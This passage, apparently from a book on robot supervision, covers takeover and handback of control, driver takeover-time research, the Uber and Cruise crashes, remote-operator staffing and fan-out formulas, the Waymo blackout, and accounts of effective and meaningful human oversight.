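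At these distances, protection has to come from limits on speed and force, and from sensors that stop the arm automatically. For example, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot, controlled by a learned model, that removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and software that monitors the joint limits stopped it before the model could send a command to the instruments.

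In the three completed operations, the model had the cutting current on for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per animal. A person who needed two seconds to react would have been too late to stop much of the cut. The researchers also set the robot to abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimeters from the point where it entered the body, and the largest error was 0.84 millimeters. A limit like this works even if nobody notices a problem, but it only covers dangers the designers thought of. Software that monitors the joints would not stop the arm from emptying the starter into the bin, so a person still has to be watching when the bowl leaves the counter.

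## Taking over control and handing it back

A stop leaves the task unfinished. If the supervisor halts the kitchen robot while it is holding the bowl of sourdough starter above the counter, someone still has to put the bowl down. In a takeover, a person does this by steering the arm directly. In a handback, the person returns control to the robot.

SUPERMAN gave the operator separate ways to stop a program and to take over from it. Pressing STOP halted all movement until the operator chose to continue or return to standby. The operator could start steering by pulling on the controls.

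That pull was an example of trading control, which passed from the robot to the person. If the person instead nudges the bowl sideways with a joystick while the robot keeps it level, the two are sharing control. Trading makes it clear who is responsible for a movement, but something can go wrong at every switch. The switches are less abrupt when control is shared, though it can be hard to tell whose command moved the arm.

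### When the person and the robot do not match

SUPERMAN needed its TAKEOVER state because the operator's replica arm no longer lined up with the working arm once a program had been running. If the replica was 10 centimeters along the bench and the working arm was at 40, copying the replica immediately would have made the working arm jump 30 centimeters.

Software can prevent the jump by waiting until the two arms line up. It can also store the 30-centimeter difference and add it to every later command, so the working arm starts from its current position. The second method is quicker, but the position of the operator's hand no longer matches the position of the arm.

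Grippers have the same problem. If a remote worker's hand controller is open when they connect, the robot may open its gripper and drop the bowl. The software should keep the gripper closed until the worker closes the controller.

Lining up the controls does not help if the worker has the wrong idea of the task:

| What differs | The actual situation | What the remote worker thinks | Possible result |
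|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The owner wants to keep the starter | Everything on the counter has to go | The worker throws the starter away |
| Held object | The bowl is full of wet dough | The bowl is empty | The worker tilts it and spills the dough |
| Scene | The pan behind the kettle is hot | The pan is cold | The worker puts it down on a plastic bag |

### What people lose while the machine works

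Psychologists say that a person who has left a task to automation is "out of the loop." In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this using a navigation task partly or fully automated by an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information.

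This is one reason researchers became interested in levels of automation between manual control and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes these intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved.

A remote worker who joins only when a robot calls for help may be worse off than the people in that experiment, because the worker has not watched the task. The worker has to learn what the robot was doing before deciding what to do next.

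Endsley and Kiris also list loss of skill as a possible cause of poor takeovers. A worker may regain awareness within a minute if the robot provides the right information, but a worker who has forgotten how to turn a full bowl without spilling it needs practice.

### How long people take to respond

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

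The table shows how some conditions changed the mean takeover time in studies that compared them directly.

| Condition | Change in mean time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s |

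The last figure comes from at most five studies. The effect of a handheld device matters for an owner who uses a phone while supervising the robot.

Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis used mean times, so some individuals could have taken much longer. If ten remote workers needed 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 18 seconds to take over, their average would be 5 seconds, but a robot that handed over control after 5 seconds would do so before two of them were ready.

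Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that this kind of lopsided distribution is typical. They conclude that no fixed time limit suits everyone, and propose predicting how long a driver will need and adding a buffer. However, if the buffer is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

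People's takeover times vary more when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper had longer and more variable times than those who had been monitoring the car.

### Touching the controls and controlling well

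Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action. Some stop measuring when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues stop at a deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. The driver may still be driving badly at either point.

| What researchers measured | Time |
|---|---|
| First response to a request or event (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 s on average |
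| Speed and steering settled (Gruden and colleagues) | 8–10 s |
| Position in the lane settled (Merat and colleagues) | 35–40 s |

The second row comes from *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024), which reports two simulator experiments. Drivers' heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle than their driving. The third row comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which analyzed 37 drivers in a simulator. In one drive, the automation switched off predictably, every six minutes, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. From about ten seconds after the switch, drivers steered more steadily in the predictable condition, but their lane position took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in both drives.

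Evidence from real roads also suggests that the danger doesn't end when the person takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

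This shows that a log entry reading "human in control" doesn't prove the danger has passed. Taking over didn't necessarily make things worse. Drivers often step in because a gap is shrinking, and it might have shrunk further without them.

### What carries over to a robot arm

None of these times can serve as a limit for a household robot, because taking over remotely could require much longer than 2.7 seconds. A driver is already at the controls, has usually practiced for years, and controls the car with a steering wheel and two pedals. A remote worker may have to turn from another task, find the right camera view, and move and turn a gripper in three dimensions while keeping a bowl level.

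Unlike a car at highway speed, a robot arm can often wait for a person to take over. A safe fallback state is one that the robot can reach by itself and in which waiting for a person is acceptably safe. With the starter, the robot could set the bowl down on a clear part of the counter and keep still. If it does this before calling for help, a worker who needs 18 seconds to take over will delay the task, but the starter won't be lost.

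The gap between the first input and good control probably carries over to robots. The robot could limit its arm to a low speed when a takeover starts, then raise the limit after the worker has made a few controlled movements. Two crashes show what can happen when a takeover comes too late or the machine doesn't wait for one.

### Tempe, 2018: a takeover request that came too late

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video.

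| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The classification kept changing between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 s before | The operator looked up at the road |
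| 0.2 s before | An alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s before | The operator turned the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator braked |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It often treated her as standing still as a result, even though she was walking toward the car's lane.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving.

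The operator had been looking down toward her phone, although Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and keep her hands and foot close to the controls. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

But the design relied on the operator to take over, and the system did not alert her in time. She turned the wheel about a second after looking up, which is quick by the standards of the simulator studies. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would hardly have helped. If she had responded in one second, she would have had 0.2 seconds left to brake. At the 0.92 g that police estimated the car could achieve, that would have cut its speed by about 4 miles per hour.

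The request had to come earlier. The classification began alternating between "vehicle" and "other" 3.8 seconds before impact, and a warning then would have given the operator more than the average takeover time. Warning at every such change would have caused false alarms on other trips, but a short tone is much less disruptive than hard braking. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's track when its classification changed, allowed stronger braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and left Volvo's safety systems on.

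### San Francisco, 2023: a car that did not wait for a person

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. Cruise (2024) gave California regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the accident and its aftermath.

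Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering firm Exponent found three errors that led to the second movement. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had its own location wrong. According to Fortune (2024), the car classified the crash as a side collision and began to pull over without detecting that she was underneath.

Cruise had remote staff who monitored accidents, but Fortune reports that the investigation never established exactly what they saw. A Cruise employee interviewed members of that team about a week after the accident. According to the notes, one worker saw "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one of the two workers declined an interview and the other didn't respond.

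In this crash, a remote worker may have seen that the car should stay where it was, but the car started to pull over almost immediately, without waiting for anyone to check its decision. A better video feed would not have made the car wait for that check.

People also seem to have shared information slowly. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. An engineer had worked out that the dragging occurred from data held at the remote assistance center.

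Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions because it gets the car out of traffic, but it was the wrong response when a person was trapped under a Cruise car. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have remained stationary.

A household robot could make the same kind of mistake if it always moved its arm back to a resting position after an unexpected contact. If the owner's sleeve was caught in the gripper, the arm would drag the owner with it. Holding the arm rigidly still would also be wrong if it was pressing someone's hand against the counter. A better default is to stop, reduce the force so that a person can push the arm away, and not move again until someone has looked.

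### Remote operators in current use

Some robot companies now treat remote takeovers as a normal part of the service. When 1X opened orders for its NEO household humanoid in October 2025, it offered to let owners schedule a remote worker to guide the robot through chores it had not learned. The worker can make up for a weak model but also sees inside the home, so the owner should know when someone is connected and be able to refuse the connection.

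Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. One of them, Weave, is developing home robots and has put earlier versions in businesses around San Francisco to fold laundry. Remote specialists step in when the robot cannot fold an item presentably. Including Weave's data in the model's initial training halved interventions per load.

The other company, Ultra, uses robots to pack warehouse orders and has a remote team for cases the model cannot handle. One robot ran for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If the shift lasted eight hours and a person steered whenever the robot was not autonomous, that person steered for about 17 minutes. At 99.6 percent, it would be about two minutes. As robots improve, workers therefore get less practice on each machine, and the remaining cases are probably harder on average, one of the ironies Bainbridge described.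 Regular simulator practice would help. Zhang and colleagues found that a second takeover is about a second faster than a first, which suggests that even a little practice is useful.

Ultra also uses data from these interventions to improve the next model, so a single human mistake can have lasting effects. If a remote worker throws away a sourdough starter and the company treats the recording as a good example, other robots may learn to do the same. Before adding a takeover to the training data, someone should check that the outcome was what the customer wanted.

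### Sharing control with a joystick

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines trading and sharing control. Its system is for people with limited movement, who may be able to speak and push a joystick but find it tiring to steer a robot arm through a whole task. The user says what to do, and an unmodified π0.5 model makes the large movements. Just before the gripper closes or opens, when such models often fail, the system prompts the user for help.

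The system holds the gripper when a small neural network estimates from the wrist camera image that the arm is about to grasp or release something, and the VLA is also planning to move the gripper. It then notifies the user on a screen and through the joystick. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

The joystick command does not simply replace the VLA's movement. The system looks for a movement that fits both:

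p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a)

Here a is the movement and u is the joystick command. p(a) is the probability the VLA assigns to each movement, and p(u | a) measures how well each movement fits the command. In the simplest case, where there is only one direction and both terms are bell curves, the result is an average of their centers, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance.

For example, the VLA wants to move right at 6 centimeters per second, with a variance of 4, and the user pushes left at 2, with a variance of 1. The weights are 0.25 and 1:

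(0.25 × 6 + 1 × (−2)) / (0.25 + 1) = −0.4

The arm moves left, but at only 0.4 centimeters per second. If the designers give the user more authority by setting the user's variance to 0.25, it moves left at 1.5 centimeters per second. Assistron applies a more complicated version of this to a whole action chunk. Blending helps when the user and the VLA roughly agree, but it could frustrate a user who wants to do something completely different. Song and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such conflicts and give the user full control.

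In a test of Assistron, 17 novices had seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a photograph. The task had five parts, including opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup.

| Average result | Joystick only | Speech and VLA only | Assistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts completed | 96.3% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Completion time | 306 s | Ran out of time | 325 s |

Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick alone, but users gave commands for only 56.5 percent of the time, or about 183 seconds. They also reported much less mental and physical effort, but they trusted Assistron less than the joystick and rated it lower on doing what they wanted. None of the participants had a motor impairment, so it is unclear how well the system would work for its intended users.

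If the robot asked for help before opening its gripper, the kitchen supervisor would have a last chance to save the starter. But the robot would be asking where to release the bowl, not whether it belongs in the bin, so a user focused on aiming could help it throw the starter away. The approval rule for the bin would still have to apply.

### How a handback goes wrong

Researchers have studied handing control back to the machine much less than taking it over. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) described Eriksson and Stanton's experiment as probably the first in-depth study of how long drivers take to switch from manual to automated driving. For a household robot, the time this takes is probably a smaller problem than the possibility that the kitchen changed while the person was in control.

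SUPERMAN already had this weakness. The operator could resume a program after a takeover, but the program for dropping a nut into a box used fixed positions because its author assumed the box would never move. If the operator had pushed the box aside during the takeover and then resumed the program, the arm would have dropped the nut where the box used to be.

A planner can make the same mistake with a remembered location. Suppose it plans to throw away a carton of sour milk, which it remembers as "the carton to the left of the kettle." A remote worker moves the milk to reach the bowl and puts a carton of fresh juice in its place. If the robot resumes without looking again, it throws away the juice.

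The VLA can also get stuck in the previous task. In one Assistron run, the user opened the drawer and told the robot to put a grape in it. The arm stayed at the drawer until the user steered it away, then went to the grape.

The opposite mistake is to keep following a temporary correction after it should have ended. If a worker tells the robot to leave the milk alone while they move the bowl, the robot may leave the milk on the counter all afternoon.

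What counts as handing back control also matters. In Assistron, a user can take over by moving the joystick, and the VLA regains control as soon as the joystick stops. This saves effort, but a user who lets go to think also hands control back. When the robot is holding a bowl over the bin, it should keep still until the person deliberately returns control.

### A handover procedure for the kitchen robot

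In aviation, one pilot says the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first confirms it again. A robot handover needs a similar exchange, along with information about the task. Suppose a robot has approval to put a bowl of starter in the fridge but finds a jug in the way. It sets the bowl on the counter, keeps hold of it and calls a remote worker.

| Item | What the worker receives or does |
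|---|---|
| Reason | "A jug is blocking the shelf where this bowl should go." |
| State | The arm is still, the fridge door is open, and the robot has tried once |
| Objects held | A full, uncovered bowl of sourdough starter, which the owner wants to keep |
| Pending steps | Put the bowl in the fridge, close the door, throw away the sour milk |
| Acknowledgement | The worker confirms what the robot is holding, matches the controller to the gripper and presses "I have control" |
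| Resumption check | After the worker presses "robot has control," the robot looks again and updates the list before moving |

As with the robot's other displays, ordinary software should fill in the state and the approved steps. It should also block movement commands from the planner and the VLA once the worker has control. If nobody acknowledges the request, the robot stays where it is and calls someone else.

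The worker lets go of the bowl, moves the jug from the fridge to the counter, puts the bowl on the shelf and returns control. Without a resumption check, the robot might still try to put a bowl in the fridge and pick up a clean mixing bowl instead. It might also pour the jug's contents down the drain, treating the jug as part of the mess it was told to clear.

With the check, the software crosses off the starter and finds that the jug is not on the approved list. The robot closes the fridge and asks the owner where the jug should go. It also lists any instructions the worker gave during the takeover, such as "leave the milk," and asks whether they still apply. It throws the milk away only after asking these questions.

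No experiment has tested this procedure on a language-instructed robot. If Ultra's 17 minutes consisted of 30-second interventions, there would be about 35 per shift, and a 20-second handover for each would add nearly 12 minutes. A worker who only adjusts the grip on a box can limit the handover to the reason, the held object and an acknowledgement. The full procedure is worth the time when the worker has moved something, changed an instruction, or taken over near anything irreplaceable.

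## How many robots one person can oversee

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can oversee without neglecting any of them. It depends on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes. A remote worker who spends two minutes helping a robot move a jug out of a fridge can't help any other robot during that time, yet remote help is affordable only if each worker covers many robots.

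### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) defines neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the robot working well again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) shows how these two times limit the number of robots one person can oversee.

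Suppose a robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. After helping it, the worker has 20 minutes before it needs them again, which is enough to help ten other robots for 2 minutes each. Counting the original robot, that makes 11:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 20/2 + 1 = 11

Neglect time depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. A stricter standard shortens neglect time and lowers fan-out. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds without attention, robots that followed a list of waypoints performed at about 40 percent of their capacity, while robots that needed a joystick, or a new direction at each junction, had dropped to about zero. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to get stuck.

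The standard for a household robot has to cover more than progress, since a robot can make steady progress on a task while throwing away its owner's sourdough starter. If neglect time measures only progress, the formula estimates how many robots a person can keep working, without accounting for whether that person can prevent them from doing harm.

### Queues and switching

The formula assumes that the robots call at evenly spaced times and that the worker is busy for all 22 minutes of every cycle. If all 11 robots call at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for the worker, and the average wait is 10 minutes.

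Some unrelated requests overlap by chance. The table below comes from a standard queueing model in which the time between requests averages 20 minutes and each interaction averages 2 minutes, with both varying randomly.

| Robots per worker | Share of time the worker is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 0.6 minutes |
| 6 | 52% | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes |
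| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the worker should oversee no more than eight robots.

Switching between robots also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. They think understanding the situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If the worker needs an extra minute to find out what is in the bowl and why the fridge is open, each interaction takes 3 minutes and the formula gives only seven robots. A good handover summary shortens this step, so one worker can help more robots.

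Software can choose which robot the worker attends to next, but it needs a sensible rule. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a bad wheel. Software that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep sending the worker back to that robot, even though it may be best to abandon it.

### Experiments with several robots

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that robots spend waiting to the formula:

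fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

An average wait of 2 minutes reduces the number of robots from 11 to 6 (20/4 + 1). The wait includes the time a robot spends in a queue and the time before the person notices that it needs help.

They measured these waits with twelve people, most with some pilot experience. Each person supervised four simulated military drones, replanning their routes as targets and threats changed. In the busier sessions, 72 percent of the waiting happened because people hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, and much less came from queues. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the computer helped.

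The smallest drop came when the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. The largest came when the computer pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones with problems, and the corrected formula gave a capacity below the four drones they had. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which probably made the job harder.

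A robot that calls for help is less likely to be left waiting unnoticed. But it can't call for help with mistakes it can't detect, and a worker overseeing eleven kitchens is unlikely to be watching the one where such a mistake happens.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. They had eight minutes, and they lost any robot still inside at the end. They collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more with eight than with six. They lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, and chose the right robot to help less often as the team grew. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot matters compared with an object.

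None of the four prediction methods gave this answer consistently. The original formula gave a higher fan-out when they measured neglect time in larger robot teams. People with only two robots kept interfering with them, which made the neglect times look short, whereas people with eight left each robot alone until it had arrived. The version with wait times gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low. A company that tests a worker with two robots therefore can't use the formula to find out how the worker would cope with ten, and has to run the test with ten.

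### What Waymo's staffing figures mean

Robotaxis are the largest current example of a few people assisting many robots. Waymo's cars send questions to remote workers, as one did beside the school bus in Austin. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

That is about 43 cars per worker, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 as "overseeing" the fleet. But Waymo says its remote workers answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicles, so the ratio is more like the number of customers per worker at a call center than the number of cars each person watches. The fleet also includes cars that are parked or charging, and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

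The number of workers limits how much help the cars can get. If all 3,000 cars were driving and each answer took 30 seconds, the 70 workers would be fully busy once each car sent a request about every 21 minutes. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars actually ask for help. Since nobody watches the cars continuously, a worker can't be expected to catch a mistake that a car doesn't report.

### The San Francisco blackout

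On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

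Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that a car waits until a remote worker handles its request, which usually happens promptly. During the blackout, some cars waited at intersections or in traffic lanes.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described the consequences after a city hearing on March 2, 2026. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

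SFCTA says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but Waymo told the regulator that only 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The higher number may include repeated stalls by the same car. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car in operation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 400 cars share 20 remote workers, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, so about 10 workers are busy at any moment. In a blackout, each car needs help at an intersection after only 2 minutes of driving. The workers can give 40 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 10 minutes. It drives for 2 minutes, waits in the queue for 7.5 minutes, and spends 30 seconds getting its answer. The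 company would need 80 workers to avoid the queue.

### Planning for requests that arrive together

Staffing for the average day fails when one event causes many robots to request help at once (correlated demand). A household robot company would face the same problem if a software update made the planner uncertain about a common milk carton, because thousands of robots could send the same question at breakfast. The problem grows with the fleet. Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, that fleet would have about 470 remote workers on duty, but a larger staff doesn't help much if a single event can make most of the cars in a city request help at once.

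Adding workers is only one solution. Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Most questions in a blackout are nearly the same, so answering them once for the whole fleet saves hundreds of separate answers. However, a mistake in the shared answer also affects the whole fleet. A company can also stop robots from starting new tasks when the queue of requests for help is long. For example, a kitchen robot could leave the dishes until later if nobody would be free to help with a problem.

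The order in which operators answer requests for help also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line was the last to ask for help, answering requests in order of arrival would waste time on cars that were still blocked. Smith suspected that robotaxi companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo told the city hearing that it had since introduced a way of prioritizing problems.

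### What the robot does while it waits

Smith argues that a car's level of automation depends on what it does while waiting for someone to answer. Under the SAE standard for driving automation, a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 car can reach a condition of minimal risk on its own. Smith places a car at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, he considers it arguably only level 3. He has been urging SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as minimal risk.

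By this reasoning, stopping isn't enough to make a robot safe. If waiting is dangerous, the company has to guarantee that someone will answer the robot promptly. If the robot can reach a safe fallback state, a shortage of workers only delays its work. Smith also notes that a blackout could have cut off wireless communication, so the robot must be able to reach this state without a connection.

A safe fallback for the kitchen robot depends on what it is doing, and some fallbacks are safe only for a while:

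| When the robot needs help | Simply pausing | Safe fallback | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the starter past the bin | The bowl hangs over the bin | Set the bowl on the counter | Several hours |
| Putting away milk | The fridge stays open | Put the milk on any free shelf and close the door | Indefinitely |
| Walking through a doorway | The robot blocks the way out | Step aside and stand or sit against a wall | Until its battery runs low |
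| Moving a pan on a lit burner | The food burns | Turn off the burner and leave the pan there | Until the food has to go in the fridge |

The queue can then start with the robots that have the least time left. A robot that can't find a safe fallback, perhaps because the counter is full, should send an urgent request. Better still, it should check for a free space before picking anything up.

### Guiding a robot without steering it

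A company can also raise fan-out by reducing the help each robot needs. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for sidewalk robots, such as those that deliver food. A person can guide the robot without a joystick by typing a short instruction, sketching a path on the camera image, or drawing an arrow for speed and direction. A model then steers the robot and avoids obstacles.

The team first tested AURA on recorded video with deliberately inaccurate destinations, using a program to judge when the robot would need a person. They assumed each takeover lasted two seconds. High-level guidance reduced how often a person had to operate the robot by 44 percent, but reduced the time spent operating it by only 9.9 percent. Fan-out depends on that time, so if the 2-minute interactions in the earlier example became 9.9 percent shorter, the formula would give 12 robots instead of 11.

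In Ma and colleagues' trial on real sidewalks, which covered about 2.8 kilometers, a person operated the AURA robot 1.73 percent of the time, compared with 9.74 percent for the next best system. One person could not oversee 57 such robots, the fan-out that 1.73 percent alone would imply, because the trial also recorded about 17 emergency interventions per 100 meters, or one every 6 meters. A person who has to step in that often cannot leave to help another robot. The trial used only one robot, so it did not measure how many a person could guide at once.

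## Testing whether the oversight works

To know whether its remote workers would stop a robot in time to save the sourdough starter, a company has to define effective oversight and test for it. Hiring enough workers and giving each of them a camera view and a stop button does not show that they would.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions.

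| Condition | What the person needs | A kitchen supervisor who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that can change the outcome | Presses a stop button that works only after the bowl is empty |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what each action would do | Sees gray paste and does not know it is a starter |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Has watched an uneventful screen for hours and is daydreaming |
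| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk | Wants to empty the queue and approves everything |

The first condition excludes "pseudo-options," which only seem to give the person influence. A broken stop button is one example, and so is a working button that is too slow. If a remote supervisor's stop command takes two seconds to work, it can save a bowl that the robot will put in the bin in half a minute, but not a hand that is 10 centimeters from the arm. The same person can therefore have effective oversight of some hazards but only nominal oversight of others.

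Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough for a given job. They also point out that the first three conditions are the usual ones for moral responsibility. It makes little sense to hold a supervisor responsible for losing the starter if they had no way of saving it. People seem to sense this. In a drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

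### Meaningful human control

An earlier account came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask whether the whole system, including its designers and operators, is under human control. They set two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it.
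- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of, and can understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove that a system tracks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a kitchen robot that throws away anything gray and sour could have a perfect record until it worked in a home with a sourdough starter and threw the starter away.

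The two accounts often agree. Suppose the engineers know that the planner confuses starters with spoiled food, but they assume the remote workers will catch the mistakes. The workers accept that job, but they think the planner can recognize a starter. The workers lack epistemic access under the first account, and there is a responsibility gap under the second because nobody both understands the robot's limits and feels answerable for them.

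The two accounts differ when no one is watching the robot. Suppose the robot clears the counter while the owner is out. Its software never lets it put anything in the bin, and an engineer who understands its limits has accepted responsibility for the design. Sterz and colleagues would find no effective oversight of the task, because no supervisor can reduce risk while the robot works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still find the robot under meaningful human control, because they do not require an operator to be present.

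The two accounts also differ on bad intentions. If an owner has the robot throw away a housemate's starter out of spite, the oversight is ineffective under the first account because the owner's intentions do not fit the role. Under the second, the robot may be fully under control, because it does what its user wants and that user is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

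The first account is more useful for testing a supervisor at a screen, and the second for hazards that happen too fast for any supervisor to stop. Control over those hazards depends on what the designers built and on whether one of them is accountable for it.

### The case that oversight is often nominal

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Others require that people be free to override the algorithm. A third group calls for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

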